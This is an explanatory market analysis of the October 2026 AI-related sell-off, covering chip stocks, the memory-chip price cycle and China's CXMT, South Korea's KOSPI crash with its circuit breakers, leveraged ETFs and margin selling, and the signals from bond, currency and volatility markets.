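The debt that alarmed investors in October belonged mostly to chipmakers' customers, but chip shares fell much further than the rest of the market. The SOX chip index lost more than 11% in the week to October 16, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Gains 1.61% After Weekly Loss Exceeded 11%* (2026), nearly six times as much as the S&P 500. Chipmakers depend on future orders, and many of their customers would have to borrow to place them. Memory-chip makers also faced a growing Chinese competitor, after the price of their main product had nearly tripled in a year.

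### How far chip shares fell, and how far they had risen

The SOX lost 15.7% in the eight sessions after October 6, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). SOXX, a chip-stock fund that tracks a similar index, fell 16.3% over the same sessions, from $589.45 to $493.39, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell 8 Days in a Row*. The fund was still up 64% for the year, so it had nearly doubled by October 6 and then lost about a third of that gain.

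AMD, which designs processors and AI chips, fell about 19% in those eight sessions. On Friday the 16th alone, AMD lost 6.0%, Intel 5.8%, Micron 5.6% and Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips for cloud companies, 4.5%. Nvidia, the biggest seller of AI chips, lost only 1.4%.

Ehsan took Nvidia's small loss as a sign that investors still favored the leading supplier. Nvidia may also have had fewer gains to lose. Micron's shares were still up 245% for the year after falling to about $984 on October 12, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Micron Stock Dips 4% On Chinese Competitor's Breakthrough* (2026). Castellano's *AI Stocks Surge, Then Plunge* (2026) contrasted Micron's rise of more than 300% with Nvidia's shares, which had barely moved. Nvidia also owns a stake in CoreWeave, so if investors had mainly feared direct losses on CoreWeave, they should have sold Nvidia more heavily than AMD or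 Micron.

### From a customer's debt to a chipmaker's sales

A chipmaker earns money when it sells a chip and generally nothing more while the chip runs. CoreWeave can stop building data centers and still collect fees from the ones it has already filled, while Micron has to sell a similar amount next year to keep its revenue steady. So when a cloud company can no longer borrow cheaply, its suppliers' sales may fall before its own revenue does.

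A chip supplier's sales can fall short of its forecast even if its customers don't cut their spending. Suppose a cloud company spends $100 billion this year, half of it with one chip supplier, and plans to spend $140 billion next year. The supplier therefore expects its sales to the company to grow from $50 billion to $70 billion. If the company holds its spending flat instead, the supplier sells $50 billion again, 29% less than it expected.

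When a chip supplier's sales fall short of expectations, its profit falls short by a larger percentage, because many of its costs don't shrink with sales. Say materials and similar costs take 30% of sales, and the supplier has committed $20 billion to research, staff and factories. If it sells $50 billion of chips instead of the expected $70 billion, its sales are 29% lower, but its profit is 48% lower, at $15 billion instead of $29 billion.

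Chip stocks could fall as far as they did in October without anyone expecting a collapse in AI spending. Suppose investors had been sure of the 40% increase, then came to see a one-in-three chance that spending would be flat and profits would stay lower in later years too. The supplier's expected profit would drop by a third of 48%, or 16%, about as much as SOXX lost. The supplier is invented, and real investors were never that certain of the increase.

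Companies that sell machines to chip factories are even more exposed. If the supplier in the example makes its own chips and its factories are full, it needs 40% more capacity to reach $70 billion of sales, plus perhaps 10% to replace worn-out machines. If its sales stay flat, it needs only the replacements, and its equipment orders are 80% below plan. Ehsan makes the same point about how quickly chipmakers can delay new factories. Yet the equipment makers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials each lost only about 5% on October 16, roughly as much as the chipmakers. Investors apparently didn't yet expect chipmakers to stop expanding.

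CoreWeave alone is too small to explain the fall in chip shares, because its planned spending for 2026 was only about 5% of the four hyperscalers' total. Investors must have doubted the larger buyers too, or feared that trouble in the bond market would spread to them. Sebastian Raedler, a strategist at Bank of America, pointed out that forecasts of hyperscalers' capital spending had risen from $330 billion in early 2025 to $1 trillion, according to Ehsan. He warned that most of the great investment booms in history had disappointed investors, though the technology often succeeded.

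### The memory-chip cycle

Computers use two main kinds of memory chip. DRAM holds the data a processor is working on, and flash memory, also called NAND, keeps data when the power is off. AI chips need a form of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacks of DRAM chips that sit beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. HBM takes more silicon per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM, so a factory that switches to HBM produces less memory in total.

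Memory makers have gone through booms and busts for decades. When demand jumps, they can't respond quickly, because a new factory takes years to build and equip. Buyers compete for the existing chips, and prices soar. High profits then persuade every maker to expand at once, and the new factories open at around the same time, whether or not demand has kept growing. By then the makers have spent most of the money for them, so they keep the factories running as long as prices cover materials and power. Prices can therefore fall a long way before anyone cuts production.

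In 2026 the industry was in the boom. The table shows the quarter-to-quarter rise in DRAM contract prices, which makers negotiate with large customers. The figures come from TrendForce, a market research firm, as reported in 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) and EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Figures from the fourth quarter on are November forecasts for general-purpose DRAM.

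| Quarter | Rise from the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 80% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About 40% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10–15% |
| First quarter of 2027 | 5–10% |
| Second quarter of 2027 | 3–8% |
| Third quarter of 2027 | 0–5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | 0–5% |

The three increases for 2026 compound to about 2.8 times the first-quarter price. (In October TrendForce had also cited reports of a fourth-quarter rise of about 20%, which would make it three times.) The 2027 forecasts add up to a further rise of 8–31% over the year. So TrendForce expected price growth to slow sharply, but it did not expect prices to fall.

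High prices brought extraordinary profits. Micron's revenue in its latest fiscal quarter was $54.2 billion, nearly five times as much as a year earlier (Moadel, 2026, *Micron Falls 7% as a Weaker DRAM Outlook and New Tariffs Hit*). Micron can't have made anything close to five times as many chips, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices.

That makes profits fragile. The Chinese maker CXMT made a profit of 77.6 billion yuan on revenue of 150.3 billion in the first half of 2026, which implies costs of about 73 billion, including tax. If it had sold the same chips at half the price, its revenue would have been about 75 billion yuan, and it would have lost nearly all of that profit.

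Memory prices also affect the cloud companies' budgets. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that large cloud companies' capital expenditure would rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. It forecast that memory would account for 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, presumably including the memory inside the servers and AI chips the companies buy.

For every $100 the cloud companies spent in 2025, TrendForce's forecast implies $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027. Between 2026 and 2027, spending on memory rises from $93 to $202 while spending on everything else falls from $105 to $95, so memory makers would receive slightly more than the entire increase. That put them among the suppliers with the most to lose if spending stopped growing. If the cloud companies held their 2027 total at $198 and still bought $95 of other things, they would have $103 left for memory,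 about half of what TrendForce forecast.

### CXMT and the falls of October 12 and 13

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's main DRAM maker. On Saturday, October 10, its president, Cao Kanyu, told a conference in Shanghai that CXMT would start shipping denser server memory by the end of the year, according to *The China Chip Shock* (Heffernan, 2026). Each memory cell in the new design, called 4F², covers an area of 4F² rather than the usual 6F², where F is roughly the size of the smallest feature a factory can print. In principle, that fits 50% more cells into the same area, although a chip also contains other circuits that don't shrink.

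On Monday, Micron fell 3.8% and SanDisk, which makes flash memory, fell 5.9%. On Tuesday in Seoul, SK Hynix fell more than 10% and Samsung fell 7.4%, both to their lowest since August. Micron fell about another 5% in early New York trading that day.

Investors had reasons to take CXMT seriously. It had 9.5% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter, behind Samsung with 39.4%, SK Hynix with 24.9% and Micron with 23.3%. It raised 57.9 billion yuan (about $8.6 billion) by listing its shares in July, and its capacity was approaching Micron's, as ChinaTechNews.com reported. Ordinary server memory follows a common standard, so customers can switch makers fairly easily. Elon Musk wrote on X that Monday that "RAM was a low margin commodity only ~3 years ago" and compared memory with batteries and solar panels, which Chinese companies came to produce in enormous volumes.

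Even with a denser cell, CXMT is still behind its rivals. The Wall Street Journal reported that its technology trailed theirs by two to three generations, and Barron's reported that its chips cost as much as more advanced Korean and Western ones. It makes HBM only on a small scale, while SK Hynix supplies more than half of the world's HBM3E, a recent generation. Heffernan concluded that the sell-off reflected the risk to ordinary DRAM rather than to HBM. A cheaper supply of ordinary DRAM could still hurt a lot, because much of this year's profit came from its soaring price.

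The announcement explains the timing of the memory makers' losses on the 12th and 13th well, but it explains much less of the whole slide. The SOX had been falling since October 7, three days before Cao spoke. Investors also sold shares in companies that don't compete with CXMT. In *Micron Falls 5% as China's CXMT Targets Server Memory*, Moadel (2026) found it hard to explain why SanDisk, which sells no server DRAM, fell almost as fast as Micron. Fear of Chinese competition in flash could be part of the reason, since another Chinese company, YMTC, already ranked third in the world by volume. But that fear doesn't explain why Hyundai Motor was down 5.8% in Seoul on Tuesday morning (The Korea Times, *Seoul shares sharply down late Tuesday morning on tech sell-off*, 2026).

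### A correction or the start of a bust?

By Saturday the 17th, Bank of America's chip analysts had said the fall in memory shares was largely unrelated to the health of the business, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of America Analysts Tie Memory-Stock Slide to Excessive Concern* (2026). They expected memory prices, revenue and profit margins to stay at boom levels through 2027 and 2028, even if profits grew more slowly, and thought the shares' valuations had already hit bottom, 东方财富网's *美银：美股存储股估值已现周期底部特征* (2026) reported. UBS also recommended buying. Memory shares had fallen about 19% from their September highs, which brought their valuations close to July's levels, according to EconoTimes' *UBS Favors Samsung as AI Memory Stocks Slide 19%* (2026).

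Reported earnings supported the optimists. Micron had just reported a record quarter and expected revenue of about $61.5 billion in the next one. TSMC, which manufactures chips for Nvidia and AMD, had reported 41% revenue growth days before the SOX fell on October 15, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6%* (2026).

Earnings are a poor guide to when a memory boom will end, though, because they are usually highest near the peak. This is also why a memory maker's shares can look cheap just before a bust. Micron earned $33.42 a share in its record quarter, excluding some items. At that rate, it would take about four and a half years to earn $585 a share, its stock price on the morning of November 25. Investors evidently expect much worse quarters, or they would pay more. Moadel called the low price a possible "value trap."

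Contract prices were still rising in October, so there was probably no actual glut. At the end of that month, Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that the leading makers' DRAM supply would shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters, and that the shortage would worsen in 2027. But part of this shortage existed because the makers chose to restrict shipments, and they could reverse that decision if they began to worry about losing sales.

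Some of the demand was also less likely to last than it looked. According to TrendForce research from early October, summarized in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), smartphone makers were producing fewer phones as memory became more expensive, while PC makers kept buying because they expected supplies to be tight in 2027. Buyers who stock up because they fear a shortage can stop as soon as the fear passes, and then they have stockpiles to use up before they order more.

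The optimists' best argument is that customers are signing long-term contracts. Moadel (2026) reports in *Micron Climbs 4% as Bank of America Grows More Positive on Memory* that the bank's analysts grew more positive after meeting Micron's executives because customers were locking in supplies. Many of these contracts keep prices within a band. In the fourth quarter the bands held some makers' price increases below the market average, and in a slump they should slow the fall in prices, provided customers honor the contracts. Past booms had less of this protection. The contracts would also make CXMT less of a threat for a while, because customers couldn't simply switch suppliers.

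News in November supported the pessimists' view. Early in the month, the Japanese flash maker Kioxia gave a cautious forecast for the December quarter. *Micron Falls 4% as Kioxia's Cautious Outlook Hits Memory Stocks* (Moadel, 2026) described the forecast as a possible sign of a cooling market. On November 25, TrendForce lowered its outlook because Chinese cloud companies had reduced their memory orders for 2027. It still expected DRAM to remain in short supply, with prices perhaps leveling off in the second half of the year. The flash market was weaker. TrendForce had forecast a 15–20% rise in flash contract prices for the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), but by late November Moadel described flash as heading into a period of falling prices, and SanDisk's shares had lost 53%.

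Bank of America was, at the least, too early in saying that valuations had hit bottom. Micron's shares fell 17.5% on November 5 alone, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Shares Drop 17.5% as Chip and Storage Stocks Retreat* (2026), and by November 25 they had lost about a third of their value in a month. Micron reported no new earnings during that month, so the ratio of its share price to its reported earnings also fell by about a third. A threat of new tariffs contributed to the later losses.

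The bank's forecast for the business itself has held up better, since it covers 2027 and 2028 and DRAM prices had not begun to fall. But a bust would first show up in cuts like the one in Chinese orders. If American cloud companies, which buy far more, also cut their orders for 2027, the forecast would be hard to defend.

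## Why did South Korea's market fall further than its neighbours'?

Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix make up nearly half of the KOSPI, so when investors sold memory-chip shares, the whole index fell with them. On October 15 it lost 7.6%, compared with 4.9% for Japan's Nikkei 225 and 3.4% for Taiwan's main index. The two companies' weight explains only part of the difference. Foreign investors had been selling Korean shares all year, and by October some of the investors who had been buying those shares were running out of money. Koreans had also borrowed heavily to buy shares and put trillions of won into funds that must sell when prices fall.

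### The second slide in four months

The KOSPI peaked at 9,385.59 on June 19, fell to 5,262.77 on July 29 and then recovered to above 7,000, according to Lee (2026), in *KOSPI's biggest October rout problem*. It reached both extremes only briefly during the trading day. Its highest close was apparently 9,114.55 on June 22, as implied by Jun (2026), in *Foreign sell-off in Samsung Electronics, SK hynix drags KOSPI down 10%*. It closed at 5,663.24 on July 29.

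The index fell 20.7% in seven sessions between October 6 and 15 to close at 5,554.22, below its July 29 close. The record weekly fall of 14.46% that 金融界 reported was from a close of 6,625.93 on October 8 to 5,668.05 on October 16.

The closing prices below come from daily market reports such as The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares dip over 5% on tech sell-off* (2026) and Lee's *Seoul stocks plunge for 2nd day amid growing panic sell-off* (2026).

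| Date | KOSPI | Samsung (won) | SK Hynix (won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29 | 5,663 | 208,500 | 1,401,000 |
| October 12 | 6,384 | 250,500 | 1,600,000 |
| October 13 | 6,035 | 232,000 | 1,440,000 |
| October 15 | 5,554 | 210,000 | 1,262,000 |
| November 23 | 4,709 | 177,500 | 1,085,000 |
| December 3 | 5,518 | 201,000 | 1,337,000 |

### October 15, hour by hour

The Korean exchange has two automatic brakes. One, called a sidecar, briefly suspends program selling, in which computers send orders to sell many shares at once. The suspension starts when the most traded futures contract on the KOSPI 200, an index of leading companies, has been down at least 5% for one minute.

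A circuit breaker stops all trading for 20 minutes once the main index has been down at least 8% for one minute. The exchange then collects orders for ten minutes and fills them at a single price (NewsTomato, *코스피·코스닥, 미 기술주 한파에 급락*, 2026).

Both brakes came on that Thursday:

- **At the open:** The KOSPI started 5.6% lower, after CoreWeave's fall in New York overnight.
- **9:07 a.m.:** The exchange triggered a sidecar, the 27th of the year. Five minutes later it did the same on the Kosdaq, a market of smaller, mostly technology companies.
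- **12:23 p.m.:** The Kosdaq was down 8%, and a circuit breaker stopped trading there.
- **12:38 p.m.:** The KOSPI reached 5,528, also down 8%, and trading stopped there too. It was the index's tenth circuit breaker of 2026 and the first since July 29.
- **Around 1 p.m.:** Trading resumed. The index was down more than 9% at its worst, according to 金融界's *韩国KOSPI指数一度跌超9%* (2026), presumably after the halt.
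- **2:30 p.m.:** Regulators held an emergency meeting. They had not planned one that morning, NewsTomato's *양대 증시 서킷브레이커에 금융위 긴급회의* (2026) reported.
- **At the close:** The KOSPI finished at 5,554, slightly above its level when trading had stopped.

### Two companies, half an index

Samsung lost 9.5% that day and SK Hynix 11.1%. If they made up half of the index, their losses took about five percentage points off it. The other half of the market must then have fallen about 5% on average, almost exactly as much as the Nikkei. So the two chipmakers account for nearly all of the difference between Korea's fall and Japan's that day.

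Over the four sessions from October 8 to 15, Samsung fell about 20%, SK Hynix about 25% and the KOSPI 16%. By the same calculation, the rest of the index lost roughly 10%. Some of the other stocks that fell were also tied to chips. SK Square, the parent company of SK Hynix, fell 10.2% on October 15, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which makes electronic components, fell 15.4%.

Dependence on one industry isn't enough to cause such a fall, though. The chipmaker TSMC makes up a large share of Taiwan's index, which lost less than half as much as the KOSPI on October 15. TSMC doesn't depend on memory prices, and it had no Chinese rival announcing a new server memory chip that week.

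### Who was selling, and who was still buying?

Foreign investors had sold a net 200 trillion won (about $149 billion) of Korean shares in 2026 by mid-October, according to David Chung, who runs the investment firm Redpoint Partners. They were also selling during the rally, so foreign selling can't by itself explain why the market fell. Chung argued that the fall depended on who was willing to buy. Prices have to fall further when the remaining buyers are reluctant.

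The table shows net purchases in trillions of won on three days of the slide. The last column is the remainder after adding up the other three.

| Date | Foreign investors | Korean institutions | Individuals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 12 | −2.02 | −0.11 | +1.47 | +0.66 |
| October 13 | −4.51 | +1.69 | +2.23 | +0.59 |
| October 15 | −3.60 | +1.69 | +1.29 | +0.62 |

"Everyone else" is probably mostly companies buying back their own shares. Samsung finished a 15 trillion won buyback program on October 6, the day the slide began. SK Hynix had spent 37 trillion won of a planned 40 trillion by October 14. At 0.6 trillion won a day, the remaining 3 trillion would last about five more sessions. When the KOSPI fell 3.7% on October 12, Lim Seung-mi of Hana Securities cited worries that both companies might have finished buying, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares plunge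 over 3 pct on tech sell-off* (2026).

Another usual buyer, the National Pension Service, had little room to buy more. A pension fund with a fixed target for Korean stocks, set as a share of its assets, normally sells some after they rise and buys after they fall. During the rally in the first half of the year, the National Pension Service widened its permitted range around that target, and it didn't sell enough near the peak to make room for later purchases. On October 12 and 13, pension funds and similar institutions bought about 0.2 trillion won of shares, or 3% of what foreigners sold.

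Individuals kept buying in October, even though many had not recovered from their losses in July. On July 29, by contrast, they sold 2.9 trillion won of shares, far more than foreigners did, while Korean institutions bought. In October foreigners sold the most, and individuals were the largest group of buyers on two of the three days in the table. Lee's headline, "no one left to buy the dip", overstates the problem.

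Some of the money that might have supported the KOSPI went abroad. 성 (2026) reported in *美 반도체·韓 증시 '3배 베팅'* that between October 1 and 21, Korean investors bought $3.5 billion (4.6 trillion won) of SOXL, an American fund that aims for three times the daily return of a chip index. That is nearly as much as individuals spent on the KOSPI over the three days in the table.

The market had also lost a source of buying that had helped it recover in August. Investors who bet against a share borrow it and sell it, then have to buy it back to close the bet. In July, these bets equaled 27.7% of a large US-listed fund of Korean shares, and investors closed 43% of them within two weeks. By mid-October, the bets equaled only 8.7% of the fund.

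### Shares bought on credit

Individual investors had bought much of their stock with borrowed money. Brokers' loans for buying shares rose from 27.4 trillion won on August 4 to 34.3 trillion won on October 12. About 9 trillion won of that lending had gone into large chip stocks, according to *빚투 줄어도 반대매매 급증* (박, 2026).

Suppose an investor puts up 5 million won, borrows another 5 million and buys shares worth 10 million. The broker requires the shares to be worth at least 1.4 times the loan, or 7 million won. If the shares fall more than 30%, the investor has to add money or the broker sells them. SK Hynix fell 29.4% between the end of September and October 21, so an investor who bought it on these terms just before the fall would have been almost at the limit.

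The best daily figures cover a different kind of credit, in which an investor pays part of the price upfront and owes the rest a few days later. If the investor doesn't pay, the broker sells the shares. These forced sales rose from 27 billion won on October 12 to 89 billion on October 14, the most since July 31, according to *코스피 추락하는데 '빚투' 34조 육박* (이, 2026). *코스피 급락에 3000억 강제청산* (장, 2026) puts the total for the seven-session slide at 298 billion won.

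These forced sales were painful for the people involved but tiny relative to the market. On October 13 they came to 59 billion won, equal to about 0.2% of the nearly 27 trillion won of KOSPI shares traded that day. The larger effect probably came from broker loans, which fell by 2 trillion won between October 12 and 16. That drop includes loans repaid by people who sold voluntarily as well as by those whose brokers sold for them, but it is still less than half of what foreigners sold on October 13.

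### Why leveraged funds sell after a fall

A leveraged exchange-traded fund (ETF) aims to deliver a multiple of the daily return of an index or a share. To keep the multiple constant, it has to trade every day, always buying after a rise and selling after a fall.

Say a fund has assets *A* and aims at a multiple *L*. In the morning it holds investments worth *LA*, partly through borrowing or futures contracts. The index then returns *r* (a negative number if it falls), which changes two things:

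- The investments are now worth *LA*(1 + *r*).
- The fund's assets are now *A*(1 + *Lr*), so for the next day it needs investments worth *LA*(1 + *Lr*).

The fund has to trade the difference:

*LA*(1 + *Lr*) − *LA*(1 + *r*) = *L*(*L* − 1)*rA*

If the result is negative, the fund sells. On October 15 the KOSPI fell 7.57%, so a twofold fund on the index had to sell 2 × 1 × 7.57%, or about 15%, of the assets it had that morning. A threefold fund had to sell 3 × 2 × 7.57%, or about 45%. Inverse funds, which bet against the market, also sell when it falls. For a fund with a multiple of −1, *L*(*L* − 1) is 2, so it sells the same share of its assets as a twofold fund.

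Sixteen leveraged funds, each tied to either Samsung or SK Hynix alone, began trading in Korea on May 27. Regulators had reviewed them in 29 days, compared with an average of 62, to meet a date the government had already announced (Jun, 2026, *Rushed single-stock leveraged ETF rollout leaves questions of responsibility unanswered*). President Lee Jae Myung said the aim was to draw Koreans away from similar funds overseas. By August 14, individual investors had lost 2.3 trillion won on the Korean funds. The Bank of Korea had warned in July that the funds could make the market more volatile (Lee, 2026, *BOK joins warnings over Samsung, SK hynix leveraged ETFs*).

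These funds aim for twice a share's daily return. Their assets peaked at 17.6 trillion won and had fallen to 9.9 trillion by late July, according to ANI's *Leveraged chip ETFs under scrutiny in Korea* (2026). If they still had 9.9 trillion won on October 15, the formula implies they had to sell about 2 trillion won of Samsung and SK Hynix shares that day. That would be more than half of what foreigners sold across the whole KOSPI, concentrated in two companies. The true figure could be quite different, because the funds' assets changed between July and October. New money also offsets some of the selling, since a twofold fund buys two won of shares for every won it receives. Lee reports that people trying to buy at low prices in October were putting their money mainly into leveraged funds.

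Judging by the timing of the falls, these funds played a smaller role on October 15 than the formula suggests. They do most of their trading near the close, but the KOSPI had already lost 5.6% at the open and 8% by lunchtime, and it finished slightly above its lunchtime level. Traders who expected the funds to sell may have sold first, but that can't explain the opening fall, which followed the news from New York. October 12 fits the theory better because the index opened almost unchanged and closed down 3.7%, though investors were also reacting to CXMT's new memory chip.

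### What the authorities did

At an emergency meeting on October 15, regulators, the exchange and the heads of research at two brokers blamed the fall on the expected rise in interest rates, doubts about the profits from AI chips, and oil prices, but thought the market had overreacted. They promised to punish false rumors and illegal short selling and to have a contingency plan ready, according to 윤 (2026), in *이억원 "무분별한 신용공여 자제"*. Lee Eog-weon, chairman of the Financial Services Commission, led the meeting and also told financial companies to stop lending indiscriminately.

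None of this put money into the market. The KOSPI rose 2% the next day, but so did other Asian markets. The warning about lending was a sensible way to protect investors, though it may have reduced the number of buyers in the short run. In November, by contrast, regulators temporarily eased brokers' collateral rules to give investors more time before a forced sale.

Pressure for stronger measures grew as the index kept falling. *KOSPI rout fuels calls for bolder stabilization measures* (Lee, 2026) reports that investors short-sold 21.6 trillion won of shares on the two Korean markets between November 2 and 19, and that foreigners accounted for three-quarters of that. The government was reluctant to restrict short selling because it wants the index company MSCI to classify Korea as a developed market, and such restrictions had been an obstacle. On November 22 it said it was preparing a fund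 to buy shares, looser rules for buybacks and a three-month crackdown on illegal short selling.

Chung doubted that this would be enough. He estimated that the fund, the National Pension Service and SK Hynix could buy a total of 31–35 trillion won of shares, though none of these purchases was guaranteed. Foreigners had sold 55 trillion won since September. Kim Jin-wook, Citi's chief economist for Korea, estimated that households could lose 563 trillion won on shares in the second half of the year and cut their spending by 8.4 trillion as a result (Lee, 2026, *Seoul stocks lose 3.3% as AI rout tests gov't rescue plans*). The cut is only about 1.5 won for every 100 won lost, but Kim compared it to an interest rate increase of 0.5–0.75 percentage points.

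### Were Korean shares cheap?

After the October slide, Goldman Sachs estimated that Korean shares cost 5.1 times the profits companies were expected to earn over the next year, which is very low. At that price, an investor would earn nearly 20% a year if the forecast were right and profits then stayed the same. Even if profits halved, the shares would cost only about ten times earnings.

Morgan Stanley's estimate was less encouraging. It put share prices at 1.05 times companies' expected book value, which is roughly what they own minus what they owe. That was close to the historical average. Combined with the price-to-earnings ratio of 5.1, it implies that companies would earn about 21% of their book value in a year (1.05 divided by 5.1). So the shares were cheap only if companies could keep making unusually high profits, which for Samsung and SK Hynix depended on the boom in memory prices.

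Evidence up to early December suggests the boom was continuing. *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment* (Lee, 2026) reports that South Korea's exports, led by chips, doubled from a year earlier to a record $121.6 billion in November. But export figures mostly reflect current prices and existing orders, while investors were worried about 2027 and later. SK Hynix's shares had fallen 9.6% on July 29, the day it announced record quarterly profits.

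On October 15, Lee Kyoung-min, an analyst at Daishin Securities, compared the KOSPI's fall with those in seven earlier crises, including 1987, 1997, 2000 and 2008. He calculated that the index had fallen 40.4% from its June peak (the closing price gives 40.8%), close to the median of 43.7% in the earlier crises. This is weak evidence that most of the decline was over, because there were only seven cases and about half of the falls were deeper than the median.

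Anyone who bought because of these figures lost money at first. By November 23 the KOSPI had fallen another 15%, to 4,708.54, its lowest close since January 13 and almost exactly half its June high. At the end of July, Nomura had kept its target for the index at 10,000–11,000.

### Into December

The KOSPI's decline was uneven. The index rose to 5,768 on October 19, lost 3.7% the next day and briefly climbed above 6,000 later in the month. On October 30 it fell 3.5%, after results from Alphabet and Amazon disappointed investors (Jun, 2026, *KOSPI falls 3.48% as US tech earnings fuel AI investment concerns*). By November 20 it was 46.6% below its highest close of the year. Taiwan's index and the Nikkei were each down 27.7% from their peaks, and the Nasdaq Composite was down 18.1%.

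The KOSPI then rose for six sessions in a row and closed at 5,518.27 on December 3. Foreign investors had been net buyers on five of those days, and expectations that the government would use its stabilization fund also helped. Shares outside the chip industry rose too. HD Hyundai Electric, which makes power equipment, gained 20% on December 3 after the US House of Representatives passed an economic bill, according to *KOSPI rises for 6th day to hit 5,500* (Lee, 2026).

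The next day the KOSPI fell 5.0%, to 5,241.51, after a report that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets (The Korea Herald, *Seoul shares tumble 5% to end 6-day winning streak*, 2026). The Nikkei lost 2.7% (每日经济新闻, *韩国综指收跌5%*, 2026). Chip shares had led the Korean market down in October, and it still fell about twice as far as Japan's on bad news about AI.

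## Did bonds, currencies and other markets signal a bursting bubble?

Some analysts saw the October sell-off as a preview of how an AI bubble would burst, mainly because US government bonds rose while AI shares fell. For most of 2026 the two had fallen together, as inflation pushed up yields and higher yields hurt shares. The pattern changed on October 8, after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was far below the figure investors had been hearing. The Nasdaq fell more than 1%, the SOX chip index fell 3.4%, and Treasury yields also fell. 张 reports in *美银：AI泡沫破裂或引发美股、美债收益率同步下跌，OpenAI收入事件已提前预演* that Benjamin Bowler's derivatives team at Bank of America called that day the best preview of how investors would abandon AI. Yields fell again during the day six days later, when CoreWeave's shares crashed.

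The team expected this because building data centers adds to economic growth and to demand for electricity and raw materials. If the building slows, investors expect weaker growth and lower inflation, so they accept lower yields on government bonds. Nervous investors also buy those bonds for safety. During the dot-com crash, the 10-year Treasury yield fell from about 6.5% to around 4.5%. The team admitted that two days in October didn't establish a pattern.

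Rich Privorotsky of Goldman Sachs said that many investors had bought AI shares and bet against bonds, and were now closing both positions. That meant selling the shares and buying the bonds, which could push share prices down and bond prices up even if nobody had changed their mind about growth. He still thought that investors increasingly saw the credit trouble as a threat to growth.

If investors had begun to prepare for a bust, they should have moved money into safe assets, and lenders should have charged both strong and weak borrowers more. Assets unrelated to AI should also have fallen, although Bank of America's team expected the Nasdaq to fall first and hardest.

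### Did investors run for safety?

On the afternoon of Wednesday, October 14, the 10-year yield fell back to about where it had started the day. Phillips and Peck attributed the fall to nervous investors, but it only reversed a rise earlier that day, so it is weaker evidence of a bursting bubble than it first looks.

Thursday's fall in yields is more convincing. The 10-year yield dropped 0.09 percentage points to 5.10% and the 30-year yield dropped 0.10 points to 5.43%, according to Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*. The week's economic news should have pushed yields up. Producer prices had risen 1.3% in September, the most since March 2022, retail sales had beaten forecasts, and new claims for unemployment benefits had stayed below 200,000 for a fifth week. Prashant Newnaha, a strategist at TD Securities, told 金融界 that the most direct explanation was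 that falling AI shares were forcing investors to lower their growth forecasts. Yardeni drew the same conclusion.

On Friday AI shares fell sharply again, but the 10-year yield rose by about 0.01 percentage points. Oil probably caused the rise. Brent crude, the international benchmark, reached about $110 a barrel, its highest since May, which revived fears of inflation. Wallstreetcn reported that long-term yields still had their largest weekly fall in more than a year.

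There are at least two other explanations for that fall:

- **The Federal Reserve:** By the end of the week, investors put the chance of an October rate increase at only about 13%, down from more than 50% after the inflation report. Such a change normally affects two-year yields most, because they depend heavily on what the Fed does next. On Thursday, however, the two-year yield fell only slightly, so the Fed was probably not the main cause that day.
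- **The supply of bonds:** AI companies' record bond sales had been competing with Treasuries for investors who want long-term debt. If those sales stalled, more money would be available for Treasuries. Wallstreetcn reported this argument from analysts at Bank of America and Goldman Sachs. It fits Thursday's larger fall in long-term yields, but so does a lower forecast for growth.

Treasuries also offered little protection. The 10-year yield fell from 5.31% to 5.09% between October 5 and 16, enough to raise the price of a 10-year bond by about 1.7%. The SOX lost 15.7% in the eight sessions after October 6. For an investor with equal amounts in both, the gain on bonds would have offset only about a ninth of the loss on chip shares.

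Ordinary investors don't seem to have panicked. Global stock funds took in $20 billion that week, their fourth straight week of inflows, and bond funds took in $7.8 billion. Money-market funds, which hold very short-term debt and are among the safest places to keep cash, had net withdrawals of $46.7 billion. In a flight to safety, investors would normally move money out of stock funds and into money-market funds. However, weekly fund data often run only through Wednesday, so these figures may miss Thursday and Friday.

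Currencies and gold also show little sign of panic. The dollar usually rises in a worldwide scare because companies and investors need dollars to repay debts. On Thursday it weakened, which fits lower US yields and doubts about American growth better than a global rush for cash. Gold had fallen for three days before it recovered to about $4,140 an ounce on Thursday, 许 reported. The recovery fits a move into safe assets, but gold was still falling on Wednesday, when CoreWeave's shares crashed. High interest rates may have contributed to the earlier falls, because gold pays no interest.

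### How nervous were shareholders?

The VIX, an index calculated from option prices, measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move over the next 30 days. It briefly passed 22 on Friday. The VIX is quoted as an annual percentage, so a reading of 22 implies a typical move of about 6.4% in either direction over a month (22 divided by the square root of 12). Investors were worried, but much less than during the 2008 financial crisis, when the VIX passed 80.

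The index's annualized volatility over the five days beforehand was only 7.6%, equivalent to moves of about 0.5% a day, and lower than at almost any other time in the past year. Bank of America thought options dealers were suppressing volatility. A dealer who has bought options from customers limits the risk by buying shares when the market falls and selling when it rises, which dampens swings.

Many investors were still preparing for trouble. Their holdings of options that pay out when the VIX rises were close to the peak of summer 2024, which came just before a sudden market fall. The calm in the S&P 500 is therefore poor evidence that investors felt safe. The dealers' buffer could also have made a fall worse once it shrank, which some strategists expected to happen if the index dropped below about 7,700.

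### Trouble at the bottom of the junk-bond market

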